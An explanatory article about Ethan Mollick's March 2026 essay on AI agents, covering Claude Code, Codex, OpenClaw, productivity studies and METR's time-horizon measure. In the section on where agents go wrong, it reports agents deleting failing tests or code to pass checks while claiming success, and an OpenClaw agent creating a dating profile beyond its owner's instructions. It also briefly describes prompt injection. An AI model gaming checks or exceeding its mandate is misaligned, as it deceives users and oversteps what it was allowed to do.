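# Ethan Mollick's "The Shape of the Thing": the March 2026 essay on AI agents, its evidence, and what has happened since

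## What the essay argues and where it came from

"The Shape of the Thing" is an essay about artificial intelligence that Ethan Mollick published on 12 March 2026 in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He argues that AI entered a new phase in late 2025. Before then, people mostly worked with a chatbot prompt by prompt, but now they can give an AI system a whole piece of work and come back for the result.

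Mollick is an associate professor of management at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania and co-directs its Generative AI Labs. According to Wharton's page *Ethan Mollick*, he has a doctorate from MIT's business school, co-founded a startup before entering academia, and studies how AI affects work, entrepreneurship and education. The essay relies heavily on things he has tried himself. The newsletter dates from November 2022. According to podcast notes on Metacast, he planned to cover a different management paper in every post, but ChatGPT's release that month turned him from "an AI-skeptic to an AI-believer".

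### Models, chatbots and agents

A model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text, and often from images too. Taylor Pearson, who blogs for fellow non-programmers, describes today's language models as next-token predictors, meaning that they calculate what is statistically likely to follow a stretch of text. A token is a short word or part of one, and companies measure and price AI use in tokens. Researchers compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks.

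A chatbot is a model that replies each time the user types a message. An AI agent is a model that has a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a folder of files, and carries out many steps by itself before reporting back. The same model can do both jobs. The difference lies largely in the harness, the software that gives the model tools, files, memory and a loop in which to act. Mollick made this point in February 2026 in One Useful Thing's *A Guide to Which AI to Use in the Agentic Era*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, works very differently in a chat window than in Claude Code, where it can write and test software for hours at a stretch.

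"Co-intelligence" is Mollick's term for the older way of working with AI through a chatbot. It is also the title of his 2024 book, *Co-Intelligence*, a New York Times bestseller in which he urged readers to treat AI as a co-worker, co-teacher and coach. In June 2026, in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, he described the book as being about a world in which people prompted AI back and forth and added their own knowledge and skepticism. He also wrote that AI companies had never meant to stop there, citing OpenAI's charter, which had always aimed at highly autonomous systems. The book's successor, *Co-Existence*, which Penguin Random House (2026) published on 20 October, is about living with machines that are sometimes smarter than their users and sometimes fail badly.

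### The 2023 post behind the title

The essay's title refers to Mollick's October 2023 post *The shape of the shadow of The Thing*, written when ChatGPT was ten months old and OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model on the market. In that post, Mollick wrote that nobody could yet see the Thing that AI companies were building, or even the shadow it would cast over work and education, but that one could guess its general shape from the parts already available. The four parts he named were the models themselves, vision, voice, and connections to the internet and to a person's own data. Combined, they would make an AI that could serve "as personal assistant, intern, and companion". The same abilities could make a helpful coach, but he warned that they could also make a "troubling panopticon" that watches and intervenes.

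In *The impending wave of innovation in generative artificial intelligence* (2023), the academic Mark Carrigan called the passage mind-blowing. He had known about each of the new abilities but had not thought of companies combining them.

These forecasts were fairly safe, as Mollick acknowledged when he wrote that the parts were "already built, and working". They did not work well, though. When he connected Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to his email, it picked out urgent tasks but also invented messages. He came closest to describing the agents of 2026 when he used the word "intern", but his intern answered emails and gave advice. Nothing in the post suggests that in about two years people would be leaving hours of skilled work to a machine. He was more cautious about the consequences, which he thought even the AI companies could not know. He guessed that society would need most of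 a decade to absorb the models of 2023, even if development stopped that day. He ended by saying that what the Thing became in the near term would depend on people's decisions, an idea he returned to in 2026.

### The jagged frontier

Mollick also uses his idea of the "jagged frontier" throughout the essay. It is the uneven boundary of what AI can do, with some hard tasks inside it and some easy ones outside. People cannot guess which side a task falls on from how hard it feels.

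The phrase comes from an experiment he ran with eight co-authors, which circulated as a draft in September 2023 and appeared in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026, the month of the essay. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 management consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in prompting. According to the final figures in Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more subtasks on product-innovation work, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher in quality. (The 2023 draft had put the gain in quality above 40%.) The other assignment was a brand-strategy case in which remarks buried in interview notes contradicted the answer suggested by the spreadsheet.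 The right answer came from 84.5% of the consultants without AI, 70.6% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those who had also had the lesson. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the remarks in the notes, and consultants followed its answer.

GPT-4 is long obsolete, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest. People disagree about whether the jaggedness will last. Some expect AI to improve so fast that even its relative weaknesses exceed human level, or expect automated AI research to fill in the gaps. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, thinks they may be right but gives reasons for doubt in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Developers can train a model much more easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and code, than on business strategy. Some jobs depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Others involve adversaries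 who are trying to make the system fail, or require physical presence.

Mollick's argument in *The Shape of AI*, from December 2025, matters for the essay because it explains how steady progress can produce sudden change. He argued that one weak spot can hold up an entire task. In his example, researchers used an older model, GPT-4.1, to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive surveys of medical evidence. The model did about twelve work-years of reviewing in two days, but it could not open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data, so the process still needed an expert. Mollick called such a weak spot a "reverse salient", a term from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems. He argued that once an AI company fixes one, all the work it was holding up becomes possible at once, and he advised readers to watch these bottlenecks rather than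 benchmarks.

### From November to March

Mollick had been working toward the essay in public for four months. In *Three Years from GPT-3 to Gemini 3* (18 November 2025), he gave Google's new model a folder of his decade-old research files and asked for an original paper. After a few vague follow-ups, it produced fourteen pages with the strengths and weaknesses of a competent graduate student's work. He concluded that the human role was shifting from fixing AI's mistakes to directing its work. In *Claude Code and What Comes Next* (7 January 2026), he told Claude Code to invent and build a business that would earn $1,000 a month. It asked three multiple-choice questions, then worked alone for an hour and fourteen minutes and built a working shop for packs of prompts, with fake marketing claims. He attributed the leap to better models combined with better harnesses.

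*Management as AI superpower* followed on 27 January. Mollick had asked a class made up mostly of executive MBA students, few of whom had ever coded, to create a startup in four days. He judged their results about ten times further along than a pre-AI class managed in a semester, though this was his own estimate, with no control group. The post also gives a rule for when to delegate, which can be expressed as a formula. Let *H* be the hours a task would take a person, *p* the chance that the AI's attempt is good enough, and *C* the hours spent asking, waiting and checking. Someone who tries the AI once, and does the job by hand if it fails, spends *C* + (1 − *p*)*H* hours on average. Delegating therefore saves *pH* − *C* hours on average, so it saves time when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If *C* is half an hour, the break-even success rate is 50% for a one-hour task and 5% for a ten-hour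 task. Mollick estimated that delegating a seven-hour task with a 72% chance of success would save three hours, which implies a *C* of about two hours, including one hour of checking. As agents become able to take on longer jobs, delegating to them therefore makes sense even when they often fail, provided that checking time does not grow as fast as the job.

By 18 February, in his guide to which AI to use, Mollick was calling the move from chatbot to agent the most important change in how people use AI since ChatGPT launched. The guide's history supports this claim, at least for heavy users. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) observed in July that Mollick's recommendations a year earlier had still been "all about chat".

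### The argument, step by step

The March essay joins these pieces to a claim about society. Its steps are these:

1. People can now give agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw hours of human work and get back reasonable results in minutes. Mollick calls this "an era of managing AIs, rather than working with them".
2. The change results from exponential improvement, meaning growth by a roughly constant proportion in each period, so that every gain is bigger than the last. His evidence is a series of AI-made pictures and videos of otters, a graph of task length from the evaluation group METR, and scores on four other tests.
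3. Most organisations have changed remarkably little, but a few are reorganising around agents. His case is StrongDM, a security software company where a three-person team set up a process in which no human writes or reviews the code.
4. Useful agents, uneven but fast improvement and radical experiments at work together bring sudden and unpredictable disruption. Mollick saw a sample in one week of February 2026, when a fictional scenario from Citrini Research moved share prices, the payments company Block announced 40% layoffs, and the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in public over the military's use of AI.
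5. Things might settle down. AI could hit a wall, or organisations could absorb it over decades, as they have absorbed other technologies. "But I wouldn't bet on it," he writes, and one reason is recursive self-improvement (RSI), a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Leaders of the big AI companies say they are working toward it.
6. Society has no settled rules or role models for using AI at work, in schools or in government, so every organisation that finds a good use for it now sets a precedent for the rest. The chance to shape the Thing may be short.

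Some of these steps are stronger than others. "Exponential" fits the length of task an agent can finish, which has no upper limit, better than it fits a test score that stops at 100%. In the fourth step, Mollick says that the disruption "isn't speculation" because it all happened in a single week, but then concedes that none of the three events was what it first seemed: the Citrini report was fiction, Block was probably using AI as cover, and the Pentagon dispute had tangled causes. The events are still good evidence that investors, employers and officials had begun to react strongly to AI, but much weaker evidence that AI was already causing the things they reacted to. The last step is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. If progress is as fast as he thinks, a precedent set in March may not fit the tools of the following autumn, so his advice works best if progress is slower than he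 expects.

### What he reports, infers and forecasts

Much of the essay is reporting. Mollick made the otter video himself, but the test scores, StrongDM's rules, the events of February and the statements by AI executives come from others, and readers can check them. He also infers that late 2025 began a new era, that different tests show the same underlying curve, that experiments as radical as StrongDM's are "likely necessary", and that the February week previewed ordinary life. His picture of people as managers of agents is also an inference. In October 2026, writing about personal agents and swarms (large groups of agents that divide work among themselves), he said he had got something fairly large wrong.

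His forecasts have no dates, numbers or probabilities, and he writes that he does not think anyone knows anything for certain. Four of them are still definite enough to compare with events:

- **Market shocks.** Sudden revelations about what AI can do will set off rapid reactions in financial markets.
- **Jobs.** AI will have increasingly real effects on employment, though he leaves open whether they will be good or bad in the short term.
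- **Governments.** AI companies and policymakers around the world will become more entangled, with more conflict between them.
- **Capability.** AI will go on improving steeply, a bet he makes while allowing that language models may hit a ceiling or that the frontier may stay jagged.

Mollick also predicts that if AI reaches recursive self-improvement (RSI), the curves will get even steeper, "with an uncertain endpoint". He does not say how anyone would know that this had happened, and a company can use AI for most of its coding without speeding up its research.

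## Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw: AI given whole tasks

Mollick credits the new era to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw. The three agents have different makers and users, but all run on the same simple loop.

### How an agent works

A language model can only write text. It cannot open a file or run a program, so the harness lets it ask for these things in writing and then does them on its behalf. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in OpenAI's agent:

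1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's goal, some standing instructions, and a list of the tools the model may use.
2. The model reads the prompt and replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder.
3. If the reply is a request, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and replies again.
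5. When a reply contains no request, the loop ends and the user sees that last message.

Anthropic's developer documentation gives a small example of the loop. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Tests are short programs that check whether other code does what it should, and auth.ts is a code file. The model first requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then requests the contents of the file and the tests. Next it edits the file and requests another test run, and all three pass. Its fourth reply contains only a sentence reporting that it has fixed the bug, so the loop stops.

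In a chat window, the user would run the tests, copy the three error messages and both files into the chat, paste the suggested code back into the file, and run the tests again. If one still failed, the user would copy in the new error message and repeat the process. The model might write the same fix either way, but with a chatbot the user does by hand what the harness does automatically, and work stops whenever the user is away.

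The model retains nothing between replies, so Codex sends it the whole history every time. If the first prompt has *a* tokens and each step adds *b* more, then over *n* steps the harness sends *na* + *bn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens, a total that, as Bolin acknowledges, grows with the square of *n*. OpenAI reduces the computation by reusing earlier work on the unchanged part of the prompt. The context window also sets a hard limit on the number of tokens a model can handle at once. As a long job approaches that limit, the harness replaces older history with a summary, and instructions from early in the job can get lost.

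The loop normally ends when the model stops calling tools, which usually means it has assessed the job as finished. Users can also cap the number of turns or the cost. The basic loop does not check whether the model's assessment is right.

### Who made the three tools, and what they can reach

Claude Code began as a side project of Boris Cherny, an Anthropic employee. So many of the company's engineers started using it that its chief executive asked Cherny whether he was forcing them to, according to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). Anthropic introduced it to the public as a limited preview, alongside the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025 (the date given in ScriptByAI's timeline).

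Claude Code started out in the terminal, the window where programmers type commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that it can read and change files in the folder where the user starts it, reach other files with permission, and run any command the user could run. In manual mode, it asks before each edit or command. Recent versions usually start in a mode where a separate classifier blocks actions that look risky and allows most others without asking. Claude Code copies each file before changing it, so the user can undo its edits, but not a change it makes to a database on someone else's computer.

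OpenAI first used the name Codex in 2021, for a model that turned plain English into code. It released the Codex agent as a program for the user's own computer on 16 April 2025 and as a cloud service on 16 May, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI as an Agent* (2025). The cloud version worked on a copy of the user's code, and Willison (2025) reported that it returned proposed edits after about eight to ten minutes. In June, OpenAI began letting users give the cloud version internet access. The local version can change files on the user's own machine. Codex restricts which folders its own command tool can write to, but Bolin notes that this restriction does not cover other tools that users connect. OpenAI released a desktop app for managing the agents on 2 February 2026.

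Peter Steinberger, an independent Austrian programmer, built OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. He first called it WhatsApp Relay, then Clawd. He renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic's lawyers objected, and then OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. According to the announcement that day, the project had more than 100,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. By early March it had 247,000. In mid-February, Steinberger said that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would look after the project.

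OpenClaw is a free harness that runs on the user's computer. It has no model of its own, so the user connects it to Claude, one of OpenAI's models or another model. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the reporter Deni Ellis Béchard describes forwarding voice memos to it from a chat app. OpenClaw found transcription software online, installed it, transcribed the memos and saved the text to his desktop. He then told it to set up whatever it needed to telephone him, and his phone rang as he was finishing the article.

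OpenClaw stood out partly for this reach into everyday life and partly because it could act without a new prompt. According to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026), it runs continuously in the background, checks in at regular intervals, and can read files, send email and use a browser while its owner sleeps. Of the three tools, it comes closest to the personal assistant that Mollick sketched in 2023. Binns (2026) argued in *OpenClaw and Moltbook* that it felt new but wasn't. Models, tools and chat apps did all exist already, but few people had seen them working together on their own files and accounts.

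### Did the change come in late 2025?

Two of the three tools had launched by May 2025, so the tools alone cannot explain Mollick's date, and users mostly credit a model instead. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents*, by a veteran programmer who had stopped coding in 2023, names Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as the probable trigger. The author recalls that coding agents before then made plenty of mistakes, and that people needed skill and careful planning to get reliable value from them. By early 2026, the author was building ambitious software without looking at the code. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, brought further gains.

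Other programmers described a similar change at the time. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the excitement about coding agents "exaggerated" in October 2025, but by late January he was writing about a phase shift, as *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026) recounts. A change of mind like his counts for more than praise from someone selling the product. Cherny's testimony is striking but belongs in that second category. On 27 December, Willison (2025) quoted him as saying that he had completed 259 pull requests in thirty days, with Claude Code and Opus 4.5 writing every line. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review and merge.)

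Use of the tools rose quickly too. According to *OpenAI Codex (AI agent)*, OpenAI said Codex had passed 2 million weekly users by March 2026 and usage had grown fivefold since the start of the year. In February, METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits (saved changes to code) at about 4%.

Use can jump without a jump in ability, though. In Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic*, Cherny says each new model made Claude Code better and drew in more users, which sounds more like steady growth. *45 Thoughts About Agents* dates the sharp acceleration in METR's time horizons (the length of task an AI can finish) to the first "reasoning" model, released in 2024. Harnesses were improving throughout, with Claude Code sometimes getting several updates in a day, and users were learning to get more out of them.

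Steady gains can feel sudden because a modest improvement in each step of a job can take a whole class of jobs past the point where delegating saves time. Suppose a job takes twenty steps and one bad step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 36% of such jobs, while one that is right 99% of the time will finish about 82%. These figures are only an illustration, since real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes.

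This account seems to fit the evidence better than a sudden leap in ability would. "Late 2025" is a reasonable date for when heavy users noticed the change, but probably not the last such date. In October 2026, Willison wrote about another "inflection point", this time in using AI to make games.

### Do agents make programmers faster?

Older assistants mostly suggested code as people typed, and studies of them often found gains. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises two of these studies. In one, programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a set task 55.8% faster. In the other, a randomised trial with 4,867 developers at three large companies, the average gain was 26%, and junior developers got most of it.

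METR's 2025 trial found the opposite. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, had them list 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (the confidence interval, or range of plausible values, was 2% to 39%), yet the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, as Dubach (2026) notes. The trial ran from February to June 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents, but the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is still a reason to be wary of people's own estimates.

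METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long the tasks took.

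A bigger problem with the experiment was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken. If people withhold the tasks where AI helps most, the measured speedup will be too low. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimate, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found a speedup of 20% only under assumptions that favoured AI.

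Better evidence on early 2026 comes from Microsoft, which was rolling out Claude Code and GitHub's similar Copilot CLI to its engineers. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January and counted their merged pull requests until late April. The researchers used the records of engineers who never adopted the tools to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24% more than this estimate, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The researchers also applied the method to a date in October 2025, before the rollout, when it should have shown no change, and found a change of about −1%.

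The gain lasted all four months. In an earlier study of the code editor Cursor, the benefit had disappeared by the third month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues think the newer kind of tool may explain part of the difference, which would support the idea that something had changed by early 2026. Their engineers already had older forms of Copilot, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from those.

The study was not a randomised trial, however, and the keen engineers who adopted the tools first may have differed from their colleagues in ways the method did not account for. The number of pull requests also rises when people split their work into smaller pieces, and it does not reflect any added complexity in the code. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such tools. They found a larger gain with Copilot CLI, made by a Microsoft subsidiary, than with Claude Code, and they acknowledge that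 their position may have influenced the study.

People's estimates of their own gains are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said that AI had raised the value of their work to between 1.4 and 2 times what it would otherwise have been. METR asked about value because speed can mislead. Someone may use an agent to build in minutes a dashboard that would have taken days, but they might never have built it by hand. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR had a model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven staff members and estimate how long an expert would have needed for each task without AI. These estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and puts the true productivity gain substantially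 lower.

Agents can save a lot of time on single tasks while raising overall output only modestly. Dubach estimates that writing code is 25–35% of the work of producing software. If it is 30% and an agent makes it instant, the other 70% remains, so a team can do about 1.4 times as much work (1/0.7). Agents now also help with testing and documentation, which raises that ceiling. Still, Mollick's "hours of human work" done in minutes applies to a task delegated well, and a programmer's whole week will not shrink by the same factor.

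The best-supported estimate for early 2026 is a gain of about a quarter in output, at least for willing users at a large software company. This estimate predates the models released since June. Researchers also measure productivity in so many ways that their results are hard to combine. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures across the studies they reviewed, with a typical study using five.

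### What people lose, and where agents go wrong

Few of these studies compare an agent with a chatbot, as Mollick does. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 54 computer science students, who had to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their code, and half had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about how their own code worked.

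Everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did at most slightly better, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for their better starting code. Both groups used GPT-4.1, an old model, and the chatbot was much more limited than a real one, so the size of the gap may not apply to ordinary work. But the result is relevant to Mollick's picture of people as managers, because someone who does not understand the code will struggle to tell whether an agent has done the job properly.

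Agents sometimes report success on jobs they have not done properly. *45 Thoughts About Agents* describes asking an agent to change some code and get all the tests to pass. The agent worked for ten minutes and reported success. Its output included an easy-to-miss remark that seven tests did not suit the new code, so it would remove them. This was still a concern in November 2026, when *Fixed or Deleted?* tested agents running three Claude models, including the recent Fable 5.1, on repairing code that broke an organisation's rules. Agents sometimes satisfy a check by deleting the code it applies to, so the researchers used a tool that warns the agent when a file has disappeared.

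The usual remedy is to spell out what counts as success and have a second agent check the work. This works best for software, where tests can settle many questions. Second Thoughts gives a counterexample from journalism, in which Claude Code turned a reporter's interviews into slides that were mostly accurate but too bland to use, a flaw no test would have caught.

Agents that read email and web pages are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Steinberger called this an unsolved problem for the whole industry when he announced OpenClaw's name. An agent can also go beyond its instructions without an attacker. In February 2026, a student, Jack Luo, discovered that his OpenClaw agent had set up a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches. He had only told it to explore what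 it could do and to join sites for agents.

### Programmers, enthusiasts and everyone else

This "era" had probably reached only a minority of people. In February, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Codex's users had so far been mainly software engineers. OpenClaw's stars on GitHub measure interest among GitHub users, and many of those who starred it may never have run it. Even programmers were wary. Trust in AI was falling among the more than 49,000 people in a Stack Overflow survey at the end of 2025. At Microsoft, people often picked up agents from colleagues. Engineers there had roughly three times the odds of trying Copilot CLI if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager had used it recently. Most office workers had no such colleagues to learn from. Mollick concedes that "remarkably little has changed in most organizations".

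The reply is that programmers were simply first, because their work already consists of text files, commands and tests. Fortune (2026) reported in January that people with no programming background were using Claude Code to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. Anthropic had just launched Cowork, an easier-to-use version of Claude Code for people who do not code. By the autumn, OpenAI and Meta were offering personal agents, Dots and Muse, to the public.

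These launches show that agents were becoming available to everyone, but most people's idea of AI had not caught up. In November, Caulfield (2026) complained in *What working with agents is like (for educators who don’t know)* that many people debating AI in education still had a 2024 understanding of it. In his own example, he had AI rate more than 31,000 actions and statements by US presidential administrations for significance and controversy. He told an agent that a chart of the ratings was centred on 4, which he doubted was their average, and asked how to adjust it. The agent inspected the code, calculated the real averages, and suggested three changes. He liked two and had doubts about the third. The conversation looks a lot like co-intelligence, since Caulfield asked, read and decided, but the agent did the analysis by itself between his messages.

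## METR's measure of how long a task AI can finish

The second step in Mollick's argument is that AI is improving exponentially. His best evidence is a graph from METR, the Berkeley non-profit that also ran the trials of programmers' speed. The graph plots AI models' time horizons against their release dates. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that it has a given chance of finishing, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

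Mollick also uses ordinary test scores, but 70% on one test has no fixed relation to 70% on another. METR's measure is easier to interpret because people can picture an hour's work even if they have never seen METR's tasks. The drawback is that METR can only estimate a model's horizon, using a limited number of tasks and people.

### How METR makes the graph

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, and the January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the script from a list of four files. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies thirty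 times faster takes eight hours.

METR then pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. Several people usually attempt each task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours.

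AI agents attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent gets six tries at every task, within limits on tokens and time, and a program scores each try. A model can satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, so METR's staff also review suspicious runs and correct the scores. METR then fits a curve for each model that relates its success rate to task length.

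### From success rates to hours

The curve gives the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂*h* − log₂*t*))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. For each model, METR chooses the values of *h* and β that best fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, because each doubling of *t* subtracts β from the expression inside σ.

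METR also reports an 80% horizon, which follows from the same formula. σ(*x*) equals 0.8 when eˣ = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so *x* must be ln 4, or about 1.386. Setting the expression inside σ to that value gives:

β(log₂*h* − log₂*t*) = ln 4

log₂*t* = log₂*h* − (ln 4)/β

*t* = *h* · 2^(−(ln 4)/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.7. Its 80% horizon is then 12 × 2^(−(ln 4)/0.7), or about 3 hours. It would succeed at about 92% of one-hour tasks, 33% of 24-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. In the 2025 paper, models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. At a factor of six, the 80% horizon in this example would be two hours.

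### What a horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long an agent can run by itself. METR notes that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI can do. The tasks come from a few technical fields, need little background and have results that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

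The human experts in the comparison are also slowed by working on unfamiliar projects. Like new hires, METR's contractors know their field but not the particular project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models of the time did about as well on these problems as expected for tasks of the length the contractors took, and worse than expected for tasks of the length the maintainers took. If those ratios held generally, a task that METR counts as 12 hours would take someone who knew the code between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. The ratios come from only four fixes, though.

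A 50% success rate at a given task length partly reflects a mix of tasks the model reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports the same pattern across 26 models. When a model tried a task several times, the results were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each try succeeded independently with the probability given by the fitted curve. This is another example of the jagged frontier, since a model may be able to do one task but not another of the same length. Running an agent again after it fails is therefore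 less likely to help than the 50% figure suggests.

### The readings around the essay

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). Claude Opus 4.5, the model that many programmers credited with the change in late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to *The Autonomous Frontier*. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. Mollick published his essay three weeks after METR added Opus 4.6 to the graph.

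The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, roughly the pace since 2024, that is more than a year's progress. The bottom of the range is barely above the figure for Opus 4.5, so the two estimates are too imprecise to show how much AI improved that winter. METR is more confident about the trend than about any one model, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together.

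The reading still led Ajeya Cotra, an experienced forecaster, to raise her forecast. In January 2026, she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with the middle of her range running from 15 to 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she had added some because progress might be speeding up. In early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that those forecasts were much too conservative, and guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by December.

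Cotra, who now works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally and put more weight on the individual results. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Those jobs came with unusually precise specifications, which suggests that a horizon depends heavily on how precise the description of the work is.

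Cotra also wondered whether the measure stops making sense for longer tasks. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last, but a month-long software project often consists of smaller jobs that different people could do. METR already does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. If most large projects are also collections of smaller tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing others. She thought this probably would not fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months, but that it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

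METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were solving most of them. On 8 May, METR added the last point to the old graph, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published a new version of the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports its main results. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these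 capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Two weeks before the new version, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. Doubling every seven months multiplies it by about 3.3, and doubling every 3.6 months by about 10. After two years, the factors are about 11 and 100. A 12-hour horizon would grow in a year to about one 40-hour week at the slower rate, or three such weeks at the faster one. The choice of rate therefore matters much more to a forecast than an error in the starting point. Kwa and colleagues expected the horizon to reach one working month, or 167 hours, in about mid-2029. If it were 40 hours in November 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in the middle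 of 2027.

If the horizon is about a week, Cotra's January median was too low, as she said, but her revised guess has so far been too high. A week is near the top of her original range. The comparison is loose because she was forecasting for the old kind of task, and the new set is more open-ended. The year also has a few weeks left.

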